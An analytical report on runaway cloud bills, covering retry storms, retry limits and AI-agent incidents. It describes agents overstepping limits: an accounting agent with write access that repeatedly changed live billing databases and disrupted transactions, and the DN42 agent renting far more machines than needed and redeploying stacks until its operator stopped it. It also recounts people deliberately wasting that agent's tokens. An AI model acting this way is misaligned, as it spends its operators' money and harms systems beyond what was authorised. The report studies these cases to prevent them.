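AWS used to charge customers even for requests it refused. In 2024, software engineer Maciej Pocwierz created an S3 storage bucket to test an idea for a client and uploaded a few files. When he checked whether he was still within the free allowance, he found a bill of $1,300. InfoQ's *Amazon S3 Unauthorized Request Billing Issue* (2024) reports that the bucket had received nearly 100 million requests to store files in a single day.

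The requests came from strangers' computers. A popular open-source program used the same bucket name in its default settings, so every copy whose owner hadn't changed the name tried to save its backups in Pocwierz's bucket. AWS refused the requests but charged him for them. AWS doesn't log such requests by default, so he had to turn logging on to see where they came from.

*How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode* (Willison, 2024) reports that AWS charged $5 per million requests of this kind. At that price, 100 million requests cost $500, so most of the bill must have come from something else. Part of the rest was probably an extra charge for redirected requests, since about half of the requests had gone to the wrong region first.

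Anyone who knew a bucket's name could also run up its owner's bill on purpose, and names weren't hard to find. The Stack's *An attacker could run you up a huge AWS bill* mentions an engineer who found over 63,000 bucket names with a quick search of public code. AWS's "requester pays" setting, which normally charges whoever makes the request, didn't help because the bucket's owner still paid for refused requests.

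AWS refunded Pocwierz as an exception and then changed the rule for everyone. It announced the change on 13 May 2024, about two weeks after his post began to circulate, and linked it to a customer's report. Bucket owners no longer pay for requests from outside their organisation that AWS refuses for lack of permission. AWS's *Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error codes* (2024) confirmed in August that the change had taken effect in all regions.

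This seems the best remedy in any of these cases, because customers don't have to set anything up and no site has to go offline. But it covers only requests from outside the owner's organisation. According to AWS's *Billing for Amazon S3 error responses*, owners still pay for refused requests from within their organisation and for many other failed requests. If a company's own program or agent kept trying to open a bucket without permission, the company would pay for every attempt.

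### How the cases compare

The table compares the cases by the four conditions that seemed likely to turn a small mistake into a large bill. The hourly rates are rough averages.

| Case | Did it feed itself? | What ceiling applied? | How did the owner find out? | Why did nobody stop it sooner? | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milkie Way | Yes, through links between pages | 1,000 copies, but no limit on database reads | Emails the next day | The team thought the test had ended | $72,000 ($3,000 an hour), waived |
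| DataChef | Yes, through its own events | None low enough to matter | A new month's alert, after two weeks | Staff were used to the alert | $14,000 ($36 an hour) |
| FinOps Foundation | Yes, the same event kept setting it off | None low enough to matter | By chance, after a long weekend | Staff were on holiday | Over $10,000 ($100 an hour) |
| Pudwell's customer | Partly, since the new copies started no others | 1,000 copies, far more than it used | Consultants found it | Nobody was watching the account | Over $900 a month ($1.25 an hour) |
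| Netlify site | No | None available | An overdue bill | The customer could not set a limit | $104,500 ($1,100 an hour), waived |
| Cara | No | Optional, but not set | Probably emails during the surge | Stopping meant taking the app offline | About $100,000 in a week ($600 an hour) |
| S3 bucket | No, other people's programs sent the requests | None | A look at the billing page | The owner did not know about the requests | $1,300 ($54 an hour), refunded |

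The missing ceiling is the only thing all seven cases have in common. Three of the bills, including the two largest, came from outside demand, so a process doesn't have to trigger itself to become very expensive. But the difference matters when choosing a control, because a low spend cap is a much easier choice for a test than for a popular site. Milkie Way would have lost nothing of value by stopping its scraper, whereas a limit on Cara would have turned away real users.

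Most of these customers found out late, but slow billing data was clearly a cause only for Milkie Way. DataChef could have found its loop in the billing charts at any time in the second half of June, and Pudwell's customer had months to look. Faster data wouldn't have helped either of them without an alert that someone took seriously.

Milkie Way's founder watched the bill climb by $67,000, but he was probably watching old charges appear, so his case probably isn't evidence against the fourth condition, that nobody was in a position to stop the spending. Cara is a better counterexample. If Oz was describing Cara, the team heard about the cost during the surge and could have paused the app, but the bill kept growing. Someone therefore has to be both able to stop the spending and willing to accept the consequences of stopping it.

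The fastest of these processes spent over 2,000 times as much per hour as the slowest. The total bills differed much less, partly because people noticed the fast ones within days. A slow runaway process can last long enough to make up much of the difference, especially if it looks like an ordinary expense.

### Which bills become public

Customers mostly write about the bills that shocked them, so we can't infer from these cases how common such bills are or how large they usually get. Consultants publicized the smallest case here, at $900 a month, to show what they could do for other customers. Vantage and Upstash, Oz's employer, also sell products that they say will prevent bills like these.

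We also can't conclude from these seven cases that a missing ceiling causes large bills, even though none of them had an effective one. A customer whose spend cap stops a loop at $50 has little reason to write about it. To find out how much ceilings help, we'd need to know how many loops they stopped and how many customers without one never had a problem.

The accounts are much better evidence of how the loops worked. DataChef's engineer recreated the fault, and the founder of Milkie Way gives enough figures to check most of his bill. The Netlify and Cara cases are less certain, because Netlify changed its position on whether the traffic was an attack, and the logs in Cara's case contain an unexplained mismatch.

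The amounts billed also overstate what customers lost. Google and Netlify waived their two notorious bills, and AWS refunded Pocwierz, but DataChef paid, according to the title of its write-up. Dunenfeld finds that AWS often forgives all or part of such bills, especially the first time, but doesn't guarantee it. Publicity may also help. Netlify had offered to reduce its customer's bill to $5,225 before the customer posted the story, and waived it entirely afterwards, although its chief executive said that forgiving such bills was already company policy.

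## Retry storms: what outage reviews show

Retries caused only a few of the bills that customers have described, but they have prolonged some of the largest outages in cloud computing. The operators explain in their reviews how repeated requests can keep a system overloaded for hours.

### How an overload outlasts its cause

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simple retry storm. A server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Each client resends its request every four steps until it gets a reply.

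Suppose a server can handle 35 requests per step, and a surge brings 50 per step for five steps. The server falls behind by 75 requests, so a new request waits just over two steps. No clients retry, and the server clears the queue in 15 steps once demand returns to its normal 30 per step. But if a larger surge leaves 200 requests in the queue, a new request waits almost six steps, and its client sends it twice. The server soon receives at least 60 requests per step, so the queue keeps growing even though demand has returned to normal. The server also wastes much of its capacity on repeats of requests it has already answered.

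Engineers call this a metastable failure, a failure that persists after its original cause has gone. The trigger is the event that first overloads the system, such as a surge in demand or a loss of power. The sustaining effect is the feedback loop that keeps it overloaded, in this case the retries. Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the term "metastable failure", regard the sustaining effect as the root cause because many different triggers can lead to the same failure (quoted in Brooker, 2021). In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue still hadn't emptied ten minutes after the load returned to normal.

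### What operators found

At 2:19 am on 20 September 2015, a brief network fault affected some of the storage servers behind DynamoDB, AWS's database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* explains that each storage server regularly contacts a central "metadata service" to get a list of which parts of customers' tables it should hold. A server that doesn't get its list in time stops serving customers and retries. After the fault, many servers requested their lists at once. The lists had become much longer over the previous months because customers had adopted a new indexing feature, and the metadata service couldn't deliver some of them within the time limit.

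The retries slowed the metadata service so much that routine checks from unaffected servers failed too. Those servers also stopped serving customers and began retrying. By 2:37 the error rate was far higher than at any time in DynamoDB's previous three years, and it settled at about 55%. Engineers tried several times to add capacity, but the metadata service was too busy to process their commands. At 5:06 they decided to pause requests to it, which let them add the capacity. Most customers could use DynamoDB normally again at 7:10, almost five hours after the brief fault that started the disruption.

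The pause disrupted SQS, AWS's message queue service, which until then had only slightly more errors than usual. Once the engineers had finished cutting off DynamoDB's traffic, at 5:45, SQS could no longer read the data it needed and its errors rose sharply.

A bill grows when nobody is in a position to stop it, and this case suggests that having someone in that position isn't always enough. AWS's engineers were working on the problem and had the authority to act, but their first fix depended on the overloaded service. An off switch could fail in the same way if it needs the runaway service to respond.

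A similar failure followed ten years later. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an error in the system that directs programs to DynamoDB. Engineers repaired the error at 2:25 am on 20 October 2025, but by then the software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its leases, a kind of temporary registration, on many of them. It had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before it could finish, and it queued more attempts. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting the software to empty its queues. By 5:28, about three hours after the repair to DynamoDB, it had renewed all the leases.

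AWS owned the retrying programs in both cases, but many of the retries during GitHub's August 2026 outage came from its users' computers. GitHub is a service for storing and developing code. According to GitHub (2026), the outage began when traffic reached a new peak and part of its network failed to scale up. Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026) quotes GitHub's technical account of what happened next. Slow replies triggered a bug in the code editor VS Code, which repeatedly asked for new login tokens (temporary passes, unrelated to the units of text that models use). Requests to the token service rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. GitHub could hardly update everyone's editor during the outage, so its engineers blocked the requests before they reached the service and then gradually let them back in.

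Repeated calls can overload a service even if the earlier ones succeeded. Cloudflare (2025), which protects and speeds up websites, describes a bug in the dashboard where customers change their settings. Code that should have called an internal service once, when the page loaded, called it again whenever part of the page changed. Cloudflare released the faulty dashboard at 16:32 on 12 September 2025, but the internal service kept working until 17:57, a few minutes after engineers began installing a new version of that service.

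When the service restarted, everyone's dashboard tried to log in again at once and overloaded it. Engineers call such a rush a thundering herd. Extra capacity helped other programs that used the service, but not the dashboard, and one attempted fix made the outage worse. The outage ended at 19:12, after engineers limited the number of requests and reversed that fix.

Cloudflare's outage may not have been a metastable failure, because the bug was present throughout. But the service had run with the bug for 85 minutes before the outage, and it recovered before Cloudflare released a corrected dashboard. So the bug alone probably didn't cause the outage, though it left less capacity for the rush of requests after a restart. The engineers saw the extra traffic immediately but couldn't easily tell retries from new requests, which made the loop harder to recognise. Cloudflare decided to label retries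 in future.

Retries can also worsen an outage without prolonging it. In August 2026, maintenance on fibre-optic cables reduced network capacity in one of Google's regions. Google Cloud (2026) listed cascading retries among the effects in its preliminary report, but most services recovered once engineers restored the capacity. Some then needed more time to clear their backlogs.

### How often retries are to blame

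For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures. They looked for a temporary trigger, an effect that multiplied the work, and typical emergency measures such as turning requests away. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. The outages lasted from about ten minutes to three days, and in over half the cases the operators had to reduce the load directly. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade were metastable failures.

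The researchers report that retries sustained more than half of the failures, and they name eleven such cases. Their table of public cases also lists retries as the sustaining effect in AWS's December 2021 outage, which would make 12 out of 21. But one of the twelve failures occurred in a lightly loaded database cluster that recovered by itself when the trigger ended, so it doesn't really fit their definition.

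The search may also have favoured retries, because the researchers treated retries that added load as a sign of a metastable failure. Many reports were vague, so the researchers had to use their judgement. "About half" is therefore a reasonable estimate for metastable failures that companies have made public, but not for outages in general. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, describes these failures as rare and says that ordinary protections prevent or limit the vast majority of faults.

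### When retries become a bill

AWS, Cloudflare and GitHub measured these outages in hours and failed requests, not in money. An overloaded service rejects or delays work, so its limited capacity also limits how much work anyone can be charged for.

Autoscaling removes that limit, but it often also removes the reason to retry. If the simulated server doubled its capacity while 200 requests were waiting, a new request would wait less than three steps, so its client wouldn't retry. Retries are therefore most likely to become expensive when requests fail for a reason that extra capacity doesn't fix and each attempt is still billed.

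In the loop Dunenfeld describes, Telegram resent a message whenever a function missed the AWS gateway's 30-second limit. That loop meets both conditions. The function wasn't overloaded, and running more copies wouldn't have made any of them faster. AWS charges for the time a function runs, whether or not anyone is still waiting for its answer.

Dunenfeld doesn't say what the loop cost. If each run took 40 seconds with one gigabyte of memory, and Telegram resent the message after every 30-second timeout, one message would cause 2,880 runs a day, which together would cost about $1.92. If each run also sent 50,000 tokens to a language model, at the example price of $3 per million, the message would cost another $432 a day.

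The function sometimes finished in time. If one attempt in five succeeded, each message would take five attempts on average. The developer would pay about five times as much as necessary, but every loop would end by itself and the function would seem to work. The developer who reported the problem recommended calling the function through its own web address, which avoids the gateway and its time limit. The function could also confirm receipt of the message immediately and do the work afterwards.

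Language models often reply slowly, so it is easy to set a timeout that is too short. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) mentions a load test of vLLM, a program for running language models, in which clients gave up after eight seconds and tried again. The retries raised the load by 35%. This mainly slows the service when a company runs the model on its own machines, but a company that pays by the token may also be charged for the abandoned attempts.

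### Limits and budgets for retries

Limiting the number of retries seems the obvious remedy, but a limit for each request has to be very low to prevent a metastable failure. Huang and colleagues show that a system is safe if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which retries can multiply the work. This is what that means for the simulated server, which can handle 35 requests per step:

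| Retry rule | Maximum load from 30 new requests per step | Normal load that is always safe |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 30 | Below 35 |
| Retries limited to 10% of new requests | 33 | Below 31.8 |
| Retries limited to 25% of new requests | 37.5 | Below 28 |
| One retry per request | 60 | Below 17.5 |
| Two retries per request | 90 | Below 11.7 |
| Unlimited retries | No maximum | None |

With two retries per request, the server would have to run at less than a third of its capacity to be safe from every surge. Few operators would pay to leave that much capacity idle most of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that operators routinely run systems in a vulnerable state because it is more efficient.

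Engineers can instead set a retry budget, the overall limit Google recommends, as a share of new requests. At 10%, the simulated server can clear any queue because even the maximum load is below its capacity, but at 25% it can't. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a version that AWS added to its programming tools in 2016. A program starts with a stock of retry permits, and once it has used them up, it can retry only at a fixed rate.

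Retry budgets can still allow retries that have no chance of success. In tests of a long overload, *RetryGuard* (2025) found that lowering the budget from 0.25 to 0.1 reduced both retries and delays but still left some of these hopeless retries. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) proposes changing the budget as the failure rate changes and warning upstream programs to cut theirs immediately. This adds several settings to tune and, according to the paper, may not be worthwhile for a team that already has a simpler budget. After its August outages, GitHub began applying retry limits and budgets throughout its internal services, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026).

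### Waiting before a retry

With exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failure, such as one second, then two, then four. This gives a service time to recover from a short overload. But Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, warns that backoff usually postpones work instead of reducing it. Backoff does reduce work when only a few clients each wait for one request to finish before making the next, because delaying a retry also delays the client's later requests. It doesn't help if a million people each visit a website once, since new visitors don't know that earlier ones are waiting. In Brooker's simulation of a long overload with a very large number of clients, backoff made almost no difference to the extra traffic.

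Farahbakhsh and colleagues, by contrast, report that exponential backoff eliminates the failure in their model. That seems to require clients to remember earlier failures. If every new request still began with a four-step wait, clients facing a long queue would send each request at least twice, producing at least 60 requests per step, which is too many.

They prefer the server to handle new requests before repeats. The simulated server could then answer all 30 new requests in each step and use its spare capacity for five repeats. New requests would get answers in time, so their clients would stop adding retries. But the server would need to recognise repeats, which Cloudflare's engineers struggled to do.

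Jitter is a random delay that keeps clients from retrying at the same moment. If 10,000 clients lose their connection at once and each waits exactly ten seconds, they all retry together, but with random waits of up to ten seconds, about 1,000 retry per second. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that a Google service lacked randomized backoff during an outage in June 2025. As its systems restarted, they overloaded the infrastructure they relied on, and the overload took another two hours and 40 minutes to resolve. Jitter spreads requests out without reducing their number, so by itself it would do little to lower a bill.

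### Stopping calls and making repeats safe

A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service when too many of them fail. It usually lets a few through later to check whether the service has recovered. This spares the service new requests as well as retries, and the caller doesn't pay for attempts that would probably fail. The Amazon Builders' Library warns that circuit breakers can be hard to test and can delay recovery considerably, so it recommends the stock of permits instead. But when a GitHub database became overloaded on 26 August 2026, no automatic breaker reduced the incoming work. Engineers had to do it by hand, and at first they set the limit slightly too high to protect the database.

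A request is idempotent, or repeat-safe, if sending it many times has the same effect as sending it once. Suppose a program sends AWS a request to start a rented machine, but the confirmation gets lost. If the program sends the request again, its owner may pay for two machines. AWS lets the program attach an identifier to the request, and if AWS receives the same identifier again, it doesn't start another machine. This prevents the most expensive consequence of repeating a request, though it doesn't reduce the number of requests. The Telegram function could have used the same method by saving its answer to each message and returning the saved answer when the message arrived again.

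Repeat-safe requests work only if the client repeats the same request with the same identifier. Retry limits, backoff and retry budgets also depend on the client's software recognising that a call is a retry. An AI agent may respond to a disappointing result by writing a slightly different request, which gets a new identifier and a fresh allowance of retries. Jitter and circuit breakers don't depend on recognising retries, but a circuit breaker reacts only to errors, so it won't stop the agent from trying again if the service answers without an error.

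## Agent incidents that repeat the cloud patterns

Some AI agents have run up large bills by repeatedly retrying. Each of the four incidents in the table closely resembles one of the cloud cases. In all four, the software kept buying more of the same thing, whereas the agent that scanned DN42, an experimental network run by hobbyists, chose for itself what to buy.

| Incident | Cloud counterpart | Feedback path | Missing ceiling | Burn rate | How someone noticed |
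|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two research agents, $47,000 | DataChef's functions, which set themselves off through events | Each agent's question prompted one from the other | Rounds or money per conversation | $178 an hour, or under $100 by the weekly figures | From an invoice or a dashboard, depending on who tells the story |
| Accounting agent, $50,000 | Retries with no limit | A failed repair led to another attempt | Attempts per record | Over $50,000 an hour | Unclear, perhaps because it disrupted other work |
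| App written by Google AI Studio, amount unpublished | Milkie Way's scraper, which had no stopping condition | A program loop whose exit condition never came true | Calls per run | Unknown | Unclear, but the owner was running the app |
| Overnight Claude Code command, about $6,000 | Pudwell's hourly log cleaner, whose work kept growing | A schedule, with a longer history each time | Runs or money per night | About $600 an hour over ten hours | Presumably by looking the next morning |

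### Two agents that kept asking each other questions

The best-known agent bill is one that engineer Teja Kusireddy described in *We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production*, an article for the online publication Towards AI. His team at a company called GetOnStack had used the LangChain framework to build four agents that sent each other messages to help users research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first to clarify, and so on. Nothing limited the number of rounds, and the exchange ran for 11 days. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* summarizes the incident in detail.

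This is the same loop as DataChef's, with agents instead of functions and messages instead of events. If each message leads to exactly one more, the loop runs at a steady pace.

The agents spent $47,000 in 11 days, or $178 an hour, about three times what the thumbnail function costs at its quota. If they sent one message every ten seconds, each message would have cost 49 cents, the price of about 165,000 input tokens at $3 per million. The agents could have used that many by resending a long history, or several conversations may have been stuck at once.

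However, the published figures are inconsistent. ZenML gives the weekly costs of model calls as $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, a total of $25,658. An 11-day loop that ended in the fourth week can't have begun in the first, so it cost at most $25,531, the total for the last three weeks.

Okodi's *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* attributes the rest to infrastructure and computing, which would be over $21,000 for four agents in a month. Yet according to ZenML, the much more elaborate infrastructure that GetOnStack built afterwards cost about $800 a month before running any agents. The spending may instead have gone on for longer than four weeks. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a condensed republication by Data Party THU, reports that the bill reached $18,400 in the fourth week and "ultimately" $47,000. Eight more days at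 the fourth week's rate would close the gap, but according to ZenML, the team stopped the loop that week.

### How the story changed

Many people have retold this story, some with added details. In November 2025, *Tech Startups* described the four agents as handling research, analysis, verification and summary. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, points out that Kusireddy's own article mentions only "four LangChain agents". *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* nevertheless presents a dialogue between the analyser and the verifier as fact. Okodi tells a similar version but admits that the agents' names are illustrative and the dialogue is a guess based on how such systems usually fail.

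Other versions change more of the details. *Your Agent Loops Forever* (2026) attributes the bill to "someone on Reddit" with a single agent. *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days* (Goryachev, 2026) says the task should have taken an afternoon, but the system was an ongoing service for users.

Some of the added details affect the lessons people draw. Anhaia describes the verifier sending nearly the same request to clarify "section 3.2" in every round, and concludes that a duplicate-call detector would have stopped the loop in the second round. In Okodi's version, each reply adds new material and prompts new objections, so the same detector might never find a duplicate. Kusireddy's account, as ZenML summarises it, doesn't settle which version is more accurate.

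The only evidence for the $47,000 loss is GetOnStack's own account, and the retellings add no invoice, log or second witness. GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent such losses, and ZenML warns readers that the account is partly a sales pitch. Okodi is building a monitoring product too, and Anhaia's article ends by promoting his guidebook on agents.

The mechanism is believable because other developers describe smaller versions of it. In the forum thread *When you're orchestrating multiple AI agents end-to-end*, a developer reports that one agent kept asking another to clarify badly formed data. On bad days they exchanged over 20 messages before resolving the problem.

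### An accounting agent that kept trying

The $50,000 case has a better source. It comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy that draws on its own field observations. Pogorelec (2026) covered the case for the news site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) retells the case of a global financial company that gave an agent the job of resolving discrepancies in its accounts, with direct permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a damaged marker for missing data) and called a formatting tool to handle the record, but the tool failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and disrupting live business transactions.

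By default, AWS Lambda would have given up after two retries, but the agent kept starting new attempts.

Charges accumulated faster than in any cloud case in the previous sections, even Milkie Way's, where database reads peaked at $36,000 an hour. The calls were also expensive, at about $3.33 each. At $3 per million tokens, that would pay for 1.1 million input tokens, which is more than Anthropic's models can take in at once. The agent must have used a more expensive model, generated a lot of output or called another expensive service.

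The agent also made more than four calls a second, which is too fast for an agent that waits for a long answer before making its next call. Churchill writes that each attempt set off a burst of calls. If each burst had 64 calls, which three layers of retries can produce, about 235 attempts would account for all the calls, or one attempt every 15 seconds. In that case, a limit of ten attempts per record would have stopped the agent after 640 calls and about $2,100.

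Churchill prefers limits on spending and call rate that the program checks before each call. A program that stopped after 200 calls would have spent about $670. An alert would have been much less effective at this speed. InfoQ (2026) notes that a call appears in AWS's activity log within minutes, but its cost doesn't appear in the billing data until a day later. Even an alarm that stopped the agent after five minutes would have let it spend about $4,200.

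Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have found the fault, because nobody attacked the agent. That may be true of simulated attacks, but an ordinary test with a damaged record might have found it quickly.

Churchill also criticises the decision to let the agent change live databases. A spending limit would have reduced the bill, but the agent could still have done damage with its first few calls. If it had only been able to propose corrections for a person to approve, the loop would have wasted money without disrupting any transactions.

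Mandiant is better placed than a blogger to know what happened at another company. But the company is anonymous, and the details that Churchill repeats don't explain the price per call or how anyone noticed the problem. The disrupted transactions seem most likely to have alerted someone, because they would have affected people immediately. If so, the company found the problem quickly only because the agent disrupted transactions as well as wasting money.

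### A loop that an agent wrote

The Build feature in Google AI Studio is an agent that writes apps on request. In *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer describes running one of these apps in early June 2026. The app called Google's Gemini model inside a "while" loop, which repeats a step until a condition changes. The condition never changed, so the app kept making paid calls until the customer stopped it.

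The agent had already finished its work by then. The loop was in an ordinary program, like Milkie Way's scraper, and would have run the same way if a person had written it. But Milkie Way's founder had sketched the scraper's design himself, whereas this customer ran the code exactly as Build wrote it. People who ask an agent for an app are often less able to spot a missing stopping condition, and they still have to pay for the calls.

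The customer calls the bill "very high" but doesn't give the amount, so we can't work out a burn rate. The cause is also uncertain. In a second post with the same support case number, *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code in Google AI Studio Build*, the customer adds screen recordings, says the app miscalculated the cost of the session, and blames the repeated calls on missing error handling. If the app's cost display was wrong, even a user watching it could have been misled about the bill.

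A later thread, *Infinite Loop in API Request generation via Gemini AI Studio "Build" feature*, contains a very similar complaint, possibly from the same customer. Someone investigating couldn't reproduce the loop and asked for the original prompt, which the customer no longer had. The customer instead sent a list of faults from June and early July, including an app that got stuck because it didn't reset after generating something, and excessive retries after timeouts. The customer may therefore have run into several different loops.

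The app had no limit on its calls, though a simple counter would have been enough. The customer could perhaps also have set a limit outside the app. PPC Land reports that Google has introduced monthly spend caps for individual projects in AI Studio, but customers have to set them. It's unclear from the posts whether this project had one.

Getting help was difficult too. Google's billing support told the customer to take the problem to the forum. Another customer, Ryan_L, complained there about a bill for several hundred dollars in the post *URGENT*, and a reply said to contact billing support. Ryan_L's logs showed that a single Gemini call had hit an error and then continued for 37 hours and 41 minutes.

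### A command that repeated overnight

A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reportedly set one of its commands to repeat overnight and ran up a bill of about $6,000.

A scheduled job is easy to budget for if every run starts from scratch, because twenty runs cost about twenty times as much as one. But if each run continues the same conversation, the cost per run grows, as it did with Pudwell's log cleaner.

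The $6,000 figure is unconfirmed, and a long conversation history alone isn't enough to explain it. Suppose the command ran every half hour for ten hours, and the conversation had already reached a million tokens. The five-minute cache would have expired before each run, so the program would have stored the whole history again each time. At the example price, that would cost $3.75 a run, or $75 for the night.

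A $6,000 total would mean that each run cost $300, which is possible if the command started an agent that made many calls each time. Without caching, 100 calls with the full history would cost that much. With caching, it would take about 1,000, or one every 1.8 seconds, which seems too many for a single agent. So probably the user was using a more expensive model or running several agents at once, or caching wasn't working. In any of these cases, the long history would have made every call more expensive.

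Of the four incidents, this one is the most like a forgotten machine, because a schedule kept it going. But multiplying an hourly price by the number of hours underestimates the cost if each run is more expensive than the last. Starting a new conversation for each run would have made the cost predictable, provided the command didn't need the earlier conversation. Limiting the number of runs would also have helped, though not much if most of the money went on a few very long runs.

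### Why health checks stayed green

A health check automatically tests whether a program is running and responding. Most monitoring systems also watch for errors and slow replies. ZenML notes that a system of agents can pass as "healthy" by these measures while it wastes money. According to Okodi, GetOnStack's system had normal response times and no errors. Okodi may have inferred that too, but we should expect it from such a loop, because the models answered every message, the system delivered the answers and the provider charged for them. Failing requests alerted engineers to the outages at GitHub and Cloudflare, but no requests failed at GetOnStack.

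The accounting agent is a partial exception, because its formatting tool did fail. An alarm on that tool might have alerted someone, but one on the paid calls probably wouldn't have, since the size of the bill suggests that most of those calls worked.

The cloud cases suggest that any program can do useless work without an obvious failure. DataChef's system looped for two weeks while producing correct results, and Pudwell's log cleaner did its job for months at an absurd price. Okodi, however, considers such quiet failure the fundamental difference between agents and traditional software, which "fails loudly".

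Useless work is easier to recognise in a simple program than in an agent. A thumbnail function should run about once per uploaded picture, so if it runs a thousand times per upload, something is wrong. Agents have no such standard, and their longest runs may be useful attempts at hard problems.

Teams could instead divide an agent's total spending by the number of tasks it finishes. They would have to include spending on unfinished tasks, because a stuck conversation never finishes and would otherwise be left out. But on a busy service, one stuck conversation might hardly change the total. A list of the oldest unfinished tasks would make it easier to spot. A research question that two agents had been discussing for 11 days would probably have been at the top.

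### What a model adds to the loop

Code determines whether a cloud loop stops, while an agent loop often relies on a model's assessment. A writer for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, planned a system in which one agent would criticise a solution and another would fix it, repeating until the critic said "good enough" or the fixer said "can't fix this".

Suppose the critic has a 20% chance of accepting each draft, regardless of what happened before. The agents then need five rounds on average, and the chance that they need more than 50 is about one in 70,000. A developer could test this system for weeks without seeing a long loop. These odds also mean that bad luck can't explain an 11-day loop. Something must have made it almost impossible for the agents to finish, such as a request for data that neither of them had.

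Bad data seems to have played this role in two of the cases. The accounting agent couldn't repair its null value, and the pair described on the forum kept looping over malformed data. Developers may therefore learn more from a few tests with missing or damaged input than from thousands with good input.

An agent can also end a loop itself by judging from the conversation so far that it should give up, which a function that keeps making thumbnails of thumbnails can't do. This probably ends many loops before anyone hears of them, but it isn't dependable. In *What Broke When We Let Agents Talk to Each Other*, a developer recounts assuming that agents passing a problem between them would always reach a result, until an incident showed otherwise. The developer's system now limits each job to three times the planned number of steps and pauses it when it has cost twice the estimate.

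The calls in an agent's loop can also vary. *Your Agent Loops Forever* gives a joking example of an agent that searches for the same thing fourteen times in slightly different words. A program that looks for exact repeats would miss this, but one that counts searches would catch it. Variation also makes faults harder to investigate. DataChef's engineer could confirm the cause of its loop by recreating it, because the same event always matched the same rule. An agent may respond differently the second time, so even with the original prompt, Build might have written a different app.

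Finally, each turn an agent takes can cost more than the last as its history grows, so the first hour's cost can be a poor guide to the overnight cost. A function running at its quota, by contrast, costs the same every hour.

Costs can rise even if the number of calls doesn't. Besides the loop, Kusireddy describes agents that loaded entire sets of documentation into every request. ZenML reports that a typical request grew from an expected 1,000 tokens to 45,000, which raised the daily cost from $30 to $1,350. A limit on the number of calls would not have prevented that increase.

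## Agent incidents in which the agent chose what to buy

A loop repeats a purchase, such as a function run or a model call, whose price the developer could have looked up in advance. In several 2026 incidents, an agent also chose which machines to rent, how much work to do or which service to use, so its choices determined both the price of each purchase and the number of purchases.

### Five large machines for a small job

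DN42 is a network that hobbyists use to practise running the technology behind the internet. On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 asked its administrators for help in joining. The writer introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network within a week, before the agent's AWS key expired. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the incident using the participants' discussions and the operator's messages.

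The administrators told the agent to read the registration guide. It answered that it couldn't write code in repositories without its user's explicit permission, although it apparently didn't need permission to rent computers.

To build the index, the agent planned a port scan, which sends messages to many addresses to find out which services answer. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the agent chose five machines with 48 processors each, plus Lambda functions and load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines. The target was a scan speed of 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. One of these machines can handle 22.5 gigabits per second, enough to meet that target, so the other four were spares. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

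The extra capacity wouldn't have made an exhaustive scan possible either. DN42 takes its IPv6 addresses (the newer, longer kind of internet address) from a block of 2¹²⁰. Participants asked the agent how long it would take to scan them all. At 25 million messages a second, roughly what 20 gigabits per second allows, it would take more than 10²¹ years. A realistic scan has to start from a list of addresses in use, which a small server can work through.

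The agent then deployed the same CloudFormation template repeatedly. CloudFormation is an AWS service that creates a set of machines and services, called a stack, from a template file, so each deployment created another copy of everything. Two stacks in one region can't have the same name, so the agent presumably changed the name or the region.

About a day later, the operator noticed the charges on their card and stopped the agent. They told the DN42 mailing list that AWS had charged them $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, enough to pay for the $5-a-month server for over 31 years.

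By a rough calculation, the agent's choice of machines raised the bill far more than its repeated deployments did. Machines of this type rent for a little over $2 an hour, so five cost about $260 a day, more than 1,500 times as much as the small server. The full bill would pay for about 25 such sets for a day. If the agent had rented 25 small servers by mistake instead, they would have cost about $4 for the day. The calculation leaves out the load balancers, functions and data traffic. These may have made up a good part of the bill, since spending it all on machines for one day would have required 6,000 processors.

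The participants also tried to make the agent expensive to run. Lan Tian describes a "silent consensus" to waste its tokens and AWS resources. They asked it for long calculations and gave it an absurd opt-out procedure to carry out. This was a kind of denial-of-wallet attack that only required talking to the agent. It isn't clear how much they added to the AWS bill, which the operator blamed on the repeated deployments.

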